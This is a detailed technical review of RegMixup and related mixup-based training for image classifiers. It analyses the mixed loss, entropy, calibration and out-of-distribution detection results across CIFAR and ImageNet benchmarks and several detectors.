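The target's entropy, $H(\tilde{y})$, depends on $\lambda$ and the two labels, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from the target, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Training can therefore lower the mixed loss only by bringing the prediction closer to the blended label.

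The fixed part also sets a minimum loss. In their paper on over-training, Liu and colleagues prove that with $C$ equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$, the average mixup loss is at least $(C-1)/2C$. This is 0.45 for ten classes, since nine pairs in ten combine different classes and their targets have an average entropy of 0.5. At $\alpha = 20$ the minimum is about 0.61, so a RegMixup network with that mixed loss may have learned its task perfectly.

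For an even blend of a cat and a dog, with ten classes in all, the target is 0.5 for each of the two. These are the losses for five possible predictions:

| Prediction | Its entropy | KL divergence | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.98, dog 0.01, the other eight share 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.62 | 2.31 |
| Cat 0.90, dog 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Cat 0.50, dog 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Cat 0.45, dog 0.45, the other eight share 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
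| All ten classes 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 2.30 |

When the prediction moves from near-certainty to an even split between cat and dog, entropy rises and the loss falls, which is the effect Pinto and colleagues have in mind. Beyond that point, more entropy increases the loss. A prediction spread evenly over all ten classes has the highest possible entropy, but almost the same loss as near-certainty that the blend is a cat. The mixed loss therefore favours doubt between the two blended classes, not uncertainty in general.

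The gradient shows the same thing. For a logit $z_c$, it is $p_c - \tilde{y}_c$, and the target $\tilde{y}_c$ is zero for the eight classes not in the blend. Every step therefore pushes their logits down as long as they have any probability, whereas a term that rewarded entropy would push them up.

Even between the two blended classes, the prediction with the lowest loss is not always the most uncertain one. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the loss is lowest for a split of 0.6 and 0.4, which has an entropy of 0.67. An equal split has slightly higher entropy and slightly higher loss. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge this difference, which is why they use the word "proxy". The difference is small at $\alpha = 20$.

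Blends of two images from the same class are a bigger exception. An even blend of two cats has a one-hot target, so the mixed loss pushes the network towards certainty, even though the image looks about as unnatural as a blend of a cat and a dog. From these pairs, the network can learn to be fully confident about some strange-looking images.

However, the cross-entropy heavily penalizes collapse on cat–dog blends. If the network gives the dog a probability of one in a million on an equal blend, the loss is at least 6.9, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An explicit reward for entropy would discourage collapse less, because with ten classes the entropy cannot exceed 2.30.

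### An explicit confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did put the entropy of the prediction into the loss. For an ordinary image of class $y$ they minimised

$$-\log p_y - \mu H(p)$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy term raises the logit of every class for which $-\log p_c$ is larger than $H(p)$, which means all the unlikely classes, whether or not they have anything to do with the picture.

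The penalty applies to clean images, so it lowers confidence where RegMixup's clean term raises it. If the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, the loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{9\,p_y}{1-p_y} = \frac{1}{\mu\,p_y}$$

At $\mu = 0.1$, Pereyra and colleagues' best value for CIFAR-10, this gives a confidence of 0.9996. At $\mu = 1$, their best value for handwritten digits, it gives only about 0.48, even for a perfectly clear digit, although the network would still rank the right digit far above the others.

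The penalty improved accuracy a little. The test error on digits fell from 1.28% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to 1.17% with the penalty. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, adding the penalty to dropout lowered the error from 7.04% to 6.77%, but it brought no improvement when training used augmentation.

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both pull predictions on clean images towards an even split over all classes. Pereyra and colleagues point out that label smoothing adds the divergence $\text{KL}(u\,\Vert\,p)$ from the uniform distribution $u$, while the confidence penalty adds $\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,u)$, which equals $\log K - H(p)$. RegMixup's mixed term instead pulls predictions on blended images towards a split over two classes.

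Pereyra and colleagues also proposed a version with a threshold $\Gamma$. It replaces the entropy term with $\mu\max(0, \Gamma - H(p))$, which penalizes only predictions whose entropy is below $\Gamma$. This is much closer to a literal penalty on entropy collapse than anything in RegMixup. The threshold made training converge faster in early trials, but Pereyra and colleagues used the simpler version for most of their experiments because it performed about as well.

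RegMixup's predecessor, *Mix-MaxEnt* (Pinto et al., 2021), also used an entropy term, which it added to the ordinary cross-entropy to maximise predictive entropy on blends of two images from different classes. For a cat–dog blend, the best prediction under that term is an even split over all ten classes, with an entropy of 2.30, whereas RegMixup's target has an entropy of 0.69. The 2021 paper called the result an "entropy barrier". RegMixup kept the phrase and still trained on blends, but replaced the entropy term with the ordinary mixup loss.

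### The entropy heat map

The main evidence for the barrier is a heat map from the experiment in which Pinto and colleagues blended 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images at 20 values of $\lambda$. The map shows how many of the 20,000 blends fall at each combination of $\lambda$ and predictive entropy for a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training, with mixup and with RegMixup.

The ordinary network's entropy was low at every $\lambda$, so it was confident even when two pictures were blended equally. Mixup raised the entropy even when $\lambda$ was close to 0 or 1, where the picture is almost unmixed. With RegMixup, the entropy was very low at both ends and high everywhere in between. Pinto and colleagues see this as a barrier of high entropy that separates known inputs from unfamiliar ones.

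The map shows that RegMixup avoids mixup's softness on nearly clean images, but it covers the region on which RegMixup trains. The clean term trains the network to give low-entropy predictions at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the mixed term trains it to give high-entropy predictions around 0.5. Seeing this pattern in the map mainly confirms that training worked. Entropy was also high around $\lambda = 0.2$ and $0.8$, which is a slightly harder test because few training blends fall there at $\alpha = 20$.

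The map also leaves out blends of images from the same class. High entropy on an even blend of two cats would suggest that the network had learned to make uncertain predictions for strange-looking pictures in general, while low entropy would mean that it does so only when it detects two different classes. The training targets favour low entropy on these blends, but the map doesn't show which outcome occurs.

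None of this covers unseen classes, which need not lie between known ones. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Blends of pairs of the 50,000 training images lie on about 1.25 billion straight lines in that space, but a photograph of a new kind of object will almost never fall on one of them. The network's response to such a photograph depends on how its training generalises.

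The result could differ between unseen classes. A fox has some features of a cat and some of a dog, so a network that has learned to split its probability between the two classes on cat–dog blends may well do the same for the fox. A wolf looks mostly like a dog, and RegMixup trains the network to be certain about pictures that look only like dogs, so there is no particular reason to expect high entropy on the wolf. CIFAR-100 includes both foxes and wolves, which is part of why it is a hard test for CIFAR-10 networks.

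High entropy on a blend also doesn't guarantee a low maximum logit. Suppose a blend has logits of 8 for cat, 8 for dog and −2 for each of the other eight classes. The prediction is almost exactly half cat and half dog, with an entropy of about 0.7. A clean cat image with a logit of 9 for cat and −1 for every other class has a confidence of 0.9996 and an entropy close to zero. Entropy separates the two images easily, but their max-logit scores are close, at 8 and 9. The mixed loss doesn't work to widen that difference, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. For a cat–dog blend, it keeps pushing the cat and dog logits further above the other eight.

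## How well does RegMixup detect unseen classes?

RegMixup trains a network on both clean and blended images. In their 2022 paper, Pinto and colleagues found that networks trained this way detected unseen classes with a higher AUROC than ordinarily trained networks in all 13 comparisons. Later tests on other networks mostly found smaller gains, and some found no gain or a loss.

### The original tests

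Pinto and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds. The researchers also compared RegMixup with a deep ensemble, which here combines five separately trained ordinary networks. These are the AUROC values on the CIFAR datasets:

| Known classes | Unseen data | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, RegMixup | WideResNet, ensemble | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, RegMixup | ResNet-50, ensemble |
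|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 89.63 | 91.25 | 88.61 | 89.63 | 91.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.00 | 96.72 | 97.53 | 93.20 | 95.39 | 96.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 90.19 | 89.52 | 87.82 | 90.04 | 90.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 81.27 | 83.26 | 79.33 | 79.44 | 81.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.68 | 89.32 | 85.07 | 82.45 | 88.66 | 85.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 83.13 | 83.40 | 79.89 | 82.56 | 82.15 |

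RegMixup improves on ordinary training by an average of 2.7 points, but the gains vary widely. They average 4.7 points with SVHN as the unseen data, 2.7 with Tiny ImageNet and only 0.6 with the other CIFAR dataset. The two networks trained on CIFAR-100 gained 9.6 and 6.2 points on SVHN, which is half of the total over all 12 comparisons, but only 0.2 and 0.1 points on CIFAR-10.

The pair of CIFAR datasets is the purer test of new classes, so a large gain on SVHN may say little about unfamiliar animals.

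The ordinary WideResNet was also unusually weak on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, raised its AUROC from 79.7% to 83.4% without any blending, and a related method raised it to 85.5%. RegMixup's gain of 9.6 points was larger, but these quite different methods achieved much of it.

The paper gives no error bars, although its results come from five runs. For comparison, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times. The AUROC of the energy score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on near-OOD data and 0.9 on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviations were 0.1 and 0.6. The large gains on SVHN are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The gains of 0.1 and 0.2 points are too small to matter in practice, even if they are real.

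### Accuracy

RegMixup improved accuracy more consistently than detection. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14 | 95.19 | 81.58 | 79.19 | 76.60 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 96.05 | 82.60 | 80.12 | 77.15 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 96.71 | 83.25 | 81.52 | 77.68 |
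| Ensemble | 96.75 | 96.23 | 83.85 | 82.09 | 78.22 |

The gains were larger under covariate shift. On artificially corrupted images, the WideResNet's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 83.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 52.5% to 59.4% for CIFAR-100. AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted versions of each image, did much better, with 90.0% and 68.2%. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, RegMixup reached 88.1% and AugMix 85.9%.

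Higher accuracy can by itself improve detection a little. Networks tend to give low confidence to images they misclassify, so these images rank below many unseen ones in confidence. With the WideResNet, RegMixup correctly classifies a net additional 1.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. If each of these went from outranking 40% of the unseen images to outranking 90%, AUROC would rise by about 0.7 points. The 40% and 90% are only illustrative, but a gain of this size would explain most of the 1.0-point gain on CIFAR-100 and little of the 3.8-point gain on Tiny ImageNet.

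### Comparison with deep ensembles

The paper's introduction says that RegMixup outperforms deep ensembles in most cases, a claim that also covers accuracy and covariate shift. But in the CIFAR detection tests, the ensemble had the higher AUROC in eight of 12 comparisons. It was ahead by 1.6 to 2.5 points on all four pairs of CIFAR datasets, where RegMixup's own gain was smallest. RegMixup was ahead by about four points on SVHN for networks trained on CIFAR-100, so the averages over all 12 comparisons are almost equal, at 88.2 for the ensemble and 88.0 for RegMixup.

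RegMixup needs much less computation than an ensemble that gives equal results. Pinto and colleagues report that it takes about 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network, while an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation.

RegMixup did better against other methods that need only one network. Only two of them beat it in any test, and both did so with the WideResNet, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unseen data. AugMix scored 89.8% to RegMixup's 89.6%. SNGP, which replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process so that uncertainty can grow with distance from the training data, scored 90.6%. But SNGP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 79.2%, four points below RegMixup's.

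### How Pinto and colleagues chose the detection score

For each method, Pinto and colleagues used whichever score suited it best. Their default was the Dempster–Shafer score, which in its usual form is

$$\frac{K}{K + \sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

where a high value means high uncertainty. They name mixup among the methods for which they used entropy instead, but not RegMixup, so RegMixup's results presumably come from the Dempster–Shafer score.

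The paper also warns against using detection results to choose training settings, because the unseen classes are supposed to be unknown. Choosing the score by how well it detects those classes breaks the same rule, and an engineer with no examples of them could not make that choice. The effect was probably small, since the two scores usually gave similar results, and the choice helped mixup rather than RegMixup.

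MSP was slightly worse in many cases. They also fitted a normal distribution to each class's features and measured an image's distance from it. This score was very competitive on CIFAR-10 but did very badly on CIFAR-100, and they considered it too unstable to use.

A score based on features might have suited RegMixup well. An appendix to the RegMixup paper compares the distance between classes in the network's features with the spread within each class. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, RegMixup gave the tightest and best-separated clusters in most cases. Tight clusters leave more empty space where an unfamiliar image could stand out, but the comparison covered only known classes, and the features of a new class may still fall inside an existing cluster.

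### Why the ImageNet-O scores are close to chance

In their ImageNet experiments, Pinto and colleagues tested detection only on ImageNet-O. RegMixup had an AUROC of 57.05, against 55.97 for ordinary training and 55.54 for mixup. All three scores are too close to chance (50) for a useful detector.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-O to be hard. They took ImageNet-22K, a larger collection, and removed the thousand classes on which ImageNet classifiers train. They kept the remaining images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the thousand classes with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. For example, triceratops is one of the thousand classes, and ImageNet-O includes a similar-looking *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

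This procedure removes every image that the ResNet-50 detected as unfamiliar, so a low score on ImageNet-O does not mean that a network would do as badly on new objects in general. The remaining images also fool other architectures. Both collections come from the same kind of source, so a detector has few differences in general appearance to exploit.

RegMixup's gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence. With 2,000 unseen images, an AUROC near 50% has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, although the error of the difference is smaller because both methods were tested on the same images. The ensemble did best on the CIFAR pairs but scored lowest here, at 53.29. This may be because averaging several ResNet-50s cancels their individual errors but keeps their shared ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues selected for.

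### CutMix and the transformer recipe

If RegMixup works because it adds a loss on clean images to the loss on blended ones, the same change might improve CutMix. Pinto and colleagues tested this as RegCutMix. They also tested the transformer recipe that picks mixup or CutMix at random, adding the clean loss to mixup, CutMix or both. The paper labels these runs "ViT", but they used the same WideResNet and ResNet-50 networks as before, so the results do not show how well RegMixup works on a transformer.

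The averages below cover the same 12 CIFAR comparisons as before:

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.34 |
| Mixup | 82.08 |
| RegMixup | 88.00 |
| CutMix | 84.82 |
| RegCutMix | 84.34 |
| Mixup or CutMix at random | 85.50 |
| RegMixup or CutMix at random | 85.35 |
| RegMixup or RegCutMix at random | 86.56 |

Adding the clean loss raised mixup's average by 5.9 points but lowered CutMix's by 0.5. RegCutMix did worse than CutMix in eight of the 12 comparisons. Adding a clean loss therefore does not improve detection with every kind of mixed image. This may be because a CutMix image, with its pasted patch, still contains sharp parts of two objects, while a heavily blended mixup image does not look like a photograph.

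The random recipe also shows that a model can be more accurate but worse at detecting unseen classes. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet was more accurate with it than with RegMixup (84.1% against 83.3%), but its AUROC on SVHN was four points lower.

### Tests with the max-logit score

In 2025, Xiong and colleagues trained their own RegMixup networks, using a ResNet-18, and tested them with MLS on the OpenOOD test sets, averaging over three runs. For a network trained on one CIFAR dataset, the near-OOD sets are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, from which OpenOOD removes 1,203 images that overlap with the CIFAR classes. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and scenes.

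| Known classes | Training | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.52 | 91.10 | 95.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | RegMixup | 89.19 | 93.18 | 96.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.05 | 79.67 | 77.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | RegMixup | 82.22 | 82.40 | 80.43 |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 82.90 | 91.11 | 86.37 |
| ImageNet-200 | RegMixup | 82.85 | 91.10 | 87.58 |

On CIFAR, RegMixup improved detection by 1.2 to 2.7 points, which supports the original paper. On ImageNet-200, it improved accuracy by 1.2 points but barely changed detection. The average AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD data was 87.00 for ordinary training and 86.97 for RegMixup, while FPR95 rose slightly, from 46.9% to 48.0%. The statement in Xiong and colleagues' supplement that RegMixup cannot outperform ordinary training in detection is true only of their ImageNet-200 results.

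The table's scores for ordinary networks match OpenOOD's. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the ordinary training on ImageNet-200 themselves, they got an average of 86.6. RegMixup is 0.3 points above that, which is still a very small lead.

Plain mixup at α = 0.2 scored 86.48, half a point below RegMixup. The gap appears to be three points in the paper's main comparison because the 84.00 listed there for mixup is, as noted earlier, the result for label smoothing.

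The strength of the blending made a much larger difference. These are the average AUROC values on ImageNet-200, with accuracy in brackets:

| α | Plain mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.48 (87.1%) | 81.50 (87.0%) |
| 1 | 84.70 (86.3%) | 82.12 (87.2%) |
| 10 | 81.82 (82.0%) | 86.97 (87.6%) |

Stronger blending (a larger α) made plain mixup worse at detecting unseen classes but made RegMixup better. Adding the clean loss while keeping mixup's usual α of 0.2 would lower AUROC by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. Checking accuracy alone would not reveal this loss, because accuracy would still be higher than with ordinary training.

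The gain from α = 0.2 to α = 10 makes sense, because with weak blending the soft labels on nearly clean images work against the clean loss. It is harder to explain why RegMixup at α = 0.2 is five points worse than plain mixup at the same α, since half of RegMixup's loss uses one-hot labels. If the mixed images in these runs included CutMix, as they do elsewhere in the paper, that could explain some of the difference, since CutMix alone scored 83.93 at α = 0.2.

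### Can RegMixup tell clean images from blends?

To explain the ImageNet-200 result, Xiong and colleagues blended pairs of known-class images, varying the second image's share from 0 to one half, and measured how well the largest logit separated the blends from clean images. At a share of 0, the blends and clean images are identical, so AUROC is 50%. It should rise as the second image becomes more visible, but RegMixup does not reliably produce this separation. As with plain mixup, they take this as a sign that the network will also be poor at separating unseen classes from known ones.

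This does not contradict the entropy heat map, because a blend can have high entropy and still have a large top logit, as in the earlier cat–dog example. The number of classes also matters. Suppose the logits of an image average zero, and the logits of the classes in the picture lie above all the others by a gap $g$. With $K$ classes, the largest logit is

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,g \quad\text{for a clean image, and}\quad \frac{K-2}{K}\,g \quad\text{for an even blend of two classes.}$$

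With 200 classes, these are 0.995$g$ and 0.990$g$, so MLS barely separates them if the gap is the same. The gap may differ in a real network, but no term in RegMixup's loss encourages a smaller gap on blends. Xiong and colleagues add a loss that does so in their own method, AugRevise.

With ten classes the two values are 0.9$g$ and 0.8$g$, which might help to explain why RegMixup gained on CIFAR-10 and not on ImageNet-200. But RegMixup also gained on CIFAR-100, where the 100 classes make the two values almost equal. Its failure to separate blends on ImageNet-200 did not make detection worse than after ordinary training, so at most it explains why detection did not improve.

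### The OpenOOD results

Zhang and colleagues tested RegMixup on ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18 and on the full ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Besides MSP, they used two detectors that alter a network's features before scoring. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH removes most of the small ones and adjusts the rest. Each cell gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC:

| Known classes | Detector | Ordinary | RegMixup | Change |
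|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.13 / 90.81 | +0.79 / +0.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | ASH | 82.38 / 93.90 | 79.38 / 92.74 | −3.00 / −1.16 |
| ImageNet | MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.04 / 86.31 | +1.02 / +1.08 |
| ImageNet | ReAct | 77.38 / 93.67 | 77.68 / 92.45 | +0.30 / −1.22 |
| ImageNet | ASH | 78.17 / 95.74 | 78.45 / 95.35 | +0.28 / −0.39 |

With MSP, RegMixup improved near-OOD and far-OOD detection by about the same amount. The ImageNet-200 gains look reliable because the standard deviation over three ordinary runs was below 0.1 points. The ImageNet gains are less certain, since there was only one run. For methods without official weights, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary network for 30 more epochs. If they did this for RegMixup, some of the gain could come from the extra training.

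They conclude that data augmentation helps detection, and helps more when combined with a powerful detector. This is true of AugMix, whose near-OOD gain on ImageNet was 1.5 points with MSP and 4.0 with ASH. But RegMixup's gains with MSP shrank or became losses with the stronger detectors.

The detector also mattered more than the training method. For the ordinary ImageNet network, switching from MSP to ASH raised far-OOD AUROC by 10.5 points, about ten times the gain from training with RegMixup and keeping MSP.

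Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which detectors should accept corrupted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of the known classes as ID and still reject new classes. On ImageNet with MSP, near-OOD AUROC fell to 60.8% for ordinary training and 61.3% for RegMixup. Far-OOD AUROC was 72.3% and 72.9%, respectively. RegMixup kept a gain of about half a point but did little to stop detectors from rejecting unusual pictures of known classes.

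### A comparison that makes RegMixup look worse

In their comparison with other training methods, Xiong and colleagues pair RegMixup with MSP but list ordinary training only with other scores, such as MLS and KNN. The difference between two such rows combines the effect of the training with the effect of the score. The table adds the missing MSP results for ordinary training, from OpenOOD. All values are averages of near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC:

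| Known classes | Ordinary, MLS | Ordinary, MSP | RegMixup, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.36 | 79.02 | 79.94 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.00 | 86.74 | 87.47 |
| ImageNet | 83.02 | 80.63 | 81.68 |

When both are evaluated with the same score, RegMixup gains 1.1 points over ordinary training on ImageNet and 0.9 on CIFAR-100. It seems to lose 1.3 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on CIFAR-100 when only ordinary training is evaluated with MLS. The RegMixup figures for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet match OpenOOD's to the second decimal place, so they do not count as a second independent test.

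One FPR95 value in the supplement looks wrong. Xiong and colleagues list a near-OOD FPR95 of 68.9% for RegMixup with MSP on ImageNet-200, against 54.8% for ordinary training, even though RegMixup's AUROC is higher. FPR95 and AUROC can both rise, but RegMixup lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 35.4% to 30.3%, and there is no similar jump on the full ImageNet.

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which RegMixup did worse under MSP. Near-OOD AUROC fell from 88.0% to 87.5% and far-OOD AUROC from 90.7% to 90.3%, whereas under MLS both rose by about two points. The MSP and MLS results for RegMixup come from different training runs, with accuracies of 95.8% and 96.3%, so the choice of score may not be the only reason they differ.

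## Does the result depend on the detector and the training recipe?

In the OpenOOD tests, RegMixup improved detection with MSP, but with ReAct and ASH the gains shrank or turned into losses. Testing a training method with a single score can therefore be misleading. In January 2026, Krumpl and colleagues published a much broader comparison of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network with eight sets of unseen data. The combination of recipe and detector mattered more than either choice alone.

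### Fifty-six versions of one network

One of the networks had ordinary training, and 15 had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Another 22 used data augmentation, including mixup, CutMix and RegMixup. Seven first learned their features by comparing images with each other, mostly without labels. Ten used newer recipes, such as torchvision's v2, that combine many changes, and the last one kept random filters in its convolutional layers. Nobody had tuned any of them to detect unseen classes.

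The table gives AUROC and FPR95 as averages over all detectors and test sets:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19 | 3.62 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 2.94 | 88.14 | 45.87 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| torchvision v2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

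Mixup lowered AUROC by 4.9 points, CutMix by 9.4 and the v2 recipe by 14.7, although all three improved accuracy. RegMixup lowered AUROC by only 0.9 points. These findings fit the OpenOOD results, since most of the 21 detectors are not MSP.

These comparisons are less controlled than those in which Xiong and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time. Krumpl and colleagues used only one published network per recipe, and these networks also differ in other settings, such as the length of training. Repeated runs of ordinary training in OpenOOD mostly varied by less than a point, so chance probably does not explain mixup's drop but could explain RegMixup's.

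The v2 network's ECE of 41% must come mainly from underconfidence. It classifies 81% of the images correctly and its confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 points. But poorly calibrated networks are not reliably worse at detection. Across all 56 networks, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was only −0.17, and it came almost entirely from the networks with adversarial training. Two recipes from timm, another software library, have similar average AUROC values, 83.5 for D and 83.1 for C1, although their ECEs are 3.0% and 22.1%.

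### Does a more accurate classifier detect unseen classes better?

Earlier studies suggested that the result depends on the detector and the training recipe. According to Krumpl and colleagues, *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze et al., 2022) found a significant correlation between accuracy and the detection of unseen classes, and *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil et al., 2023) found one across many pretrained networks with MSP as the score.

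The results for the 56 ResNet-50s support this only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level reached by ordinary training. Up to that level, Spearman's ρ between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). From that level upwards it is −0.082, and over the whole range it is 0.04.

The correlation of −0.082 understates the decline. Krumpl and colleagues apparently calculated it from the separate results for each detector and test set, which depend heavily on how hard the test set is. Averaging each network's results first, as in the table above, gives a correlation of about 0.76 for the 30 networks up to and including the ordinary one, and about −0.54 for the 26 that are more accurate.

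Higher accuracy probably does not cause the decline. Eight of the networks have accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7%, but their AUROC values range from 79.0 to 89.7. AugMix has the highest AUROC, and AutoAugment reaches 89.5. Both transform the images without changing their labels. Mixup reaches 84.1, so two networks can be almost equally accurate and still differ by more than five points in detection, depending on how they were trained. Soft labels are probably not the only cause, because the network with the lowest AUROC of the eight was trained with SupCon, a contrastive method that pulls together the features of images from the same class.

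The rise at lower accuracies also comes largely from adversarial training, which was used on half of the 30 networks in that range. In one series, as the permitted change to each image grew from 0 to 5 units, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2% and AUROC fell from 88.9 to 74.5. Most of the other networks in this range lie much closer to the ordinary network. The rise therefore mostly shows that a training method that badly damages a classifier also damages detection, which is less surprising than a general law linking accuracy to detection.

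The earlier studies reached a different answer partly because they compared different architectures. A larger or better-designed network may have both higher accuracy and more informative features. When the architecture is fixed, only the effect of training remains.

The choice of score also matters. Making fewer errors on known classes directly improves detection with MSP, because misclassified images tend to get low confidence. Among the ResNet-50s, detection rose steeply with accuracy for MSP and GEN but only modestly for KNN. Above 76.19% accuracy, detection fell markedly for ReAct and for SCALE, which rescales a network's features, but hardly at all for GEN. A study of MSP across architectures is therefore likely to find a positive correlation between accuracy and detection, while a study of ReAct across modern recipes is likely to find a negative one, and both results would be correct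 for the networks tested.

### How much depends on the pairing

For two scores, MLS and ReAct, Krumpl and colleagues give exact figures for individual recipes. The unseen data here are iNaturalist pictures:

| Training | FPR95, MLS (%) | FPR95, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| torchvision v2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

ReAct accepts about half as many unfamiliar pictures as MLS on the standard ResNet-50, but more than MLS with the more accurate v2 weights. An engineer who chose ReAct for its results on the standard network and then switched to the v2 weights would go from accepting one in six of these pictures to almost nine in ten.

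Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other. To measure it over the whole study, Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its possible sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Category of unseen data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.22 |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05 |
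| Network | 9.69 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Interaction of detector and category | 5.30 |
| Interaction of network and category | 3.39 |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66 |
| Remainder | 10.62 |

The "network" row covers differences between networks that are the same for every detector, and the "detector" row covers differences between detectors that are the same for every network. Together they explain 16.8% of the variance, which is less than the interaction between network and detector explains.

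Part of such an interaction can be an artefact, because the analysis fits 1,100 separate adjustments for 56 networks and 21 detectors, and some of them will match random variation. The published F-values, which compare each source of variation with the remainder, indicate that noise alone would produce about 2.5 of the 21 points, so this interaction is real. For the interaction of all three factors, which Krumpl and colleagues call non-trivial, noise would produce about 7.5 of the 8.7 points, which leaves little to explain.

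The 21% covers all 56 recipes, so it does not measure the effect of mixup alone. A collection with fewer adversarially trained networks or more label-softening ones would give a different figure. The figure also depends on the test data. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors do rather poorly, the interaction's share rises to about a third. The networks often differ most on supposedly easy data, such as handwritten digits, where a bad pairing of detector and recipe can fail badly on images that a good pairing easily rejects.

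Of the 21 detectors, SCALE has the best average rank across all the networks, at 5.15, followed by GRAM at 6.54. GRAM records how strongly the features within each of many layers occur together, and checks whether a new image fits the pattern of the training images. SCALE leads partly because it does extremely well on some networks, but it does a good deal worse with newer training recipes. GRAM is steadier, with an AUROC that is on average only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the ordinary one. The detector with the best average rank is therefore not necessarily the best one for a network trained with mixup.

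The ranking of training methods can also depend on the detector. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a measure that counts both errors on known classes and failures to reject unseen ones. The paper gives two values for each pair of training method and detector, and lower is better. With MSP, mixup (199 and 358) does better than CutMix (258 and 427) on both values. With KNN, mixup still does better on the first value (193 against 217), but CutMix does slightly better on the second (312 against 319).

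### What the recipes do to features and logits

The iNaturalist figures for MLS reflect a change in the largest logits. In the ordinary network, ImageNet pictures mostly have clearly larger top logits than iNaturalist pictures. With mixup, the logits cover a narrower range and the two groups overlap more. The overlap grows with CutMix and again with v2.

To see where this starts, Krumpl and colleagues examined the features that the last layer receives. One of their measures is the participation ratio, which estimates in how many directions the features really vary. If $v_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the usual formula is

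$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest, the ratio is about 1.2.

Mixup lowered this ratio, along with the total variance of the features and their average length. CutMix had a slightly stronger effect and left more features close to zero. With the v2 recipe, the variance and length collapsed, and the share of near-zero features rose more than a hundredfold. These networks classify ImageNet better than the ordinary one while apparently keeping less information about each picture. A classifier only needs features that separate its own thousand classes, and the features that don't help with this may be the ones that would reveal an unseen class.

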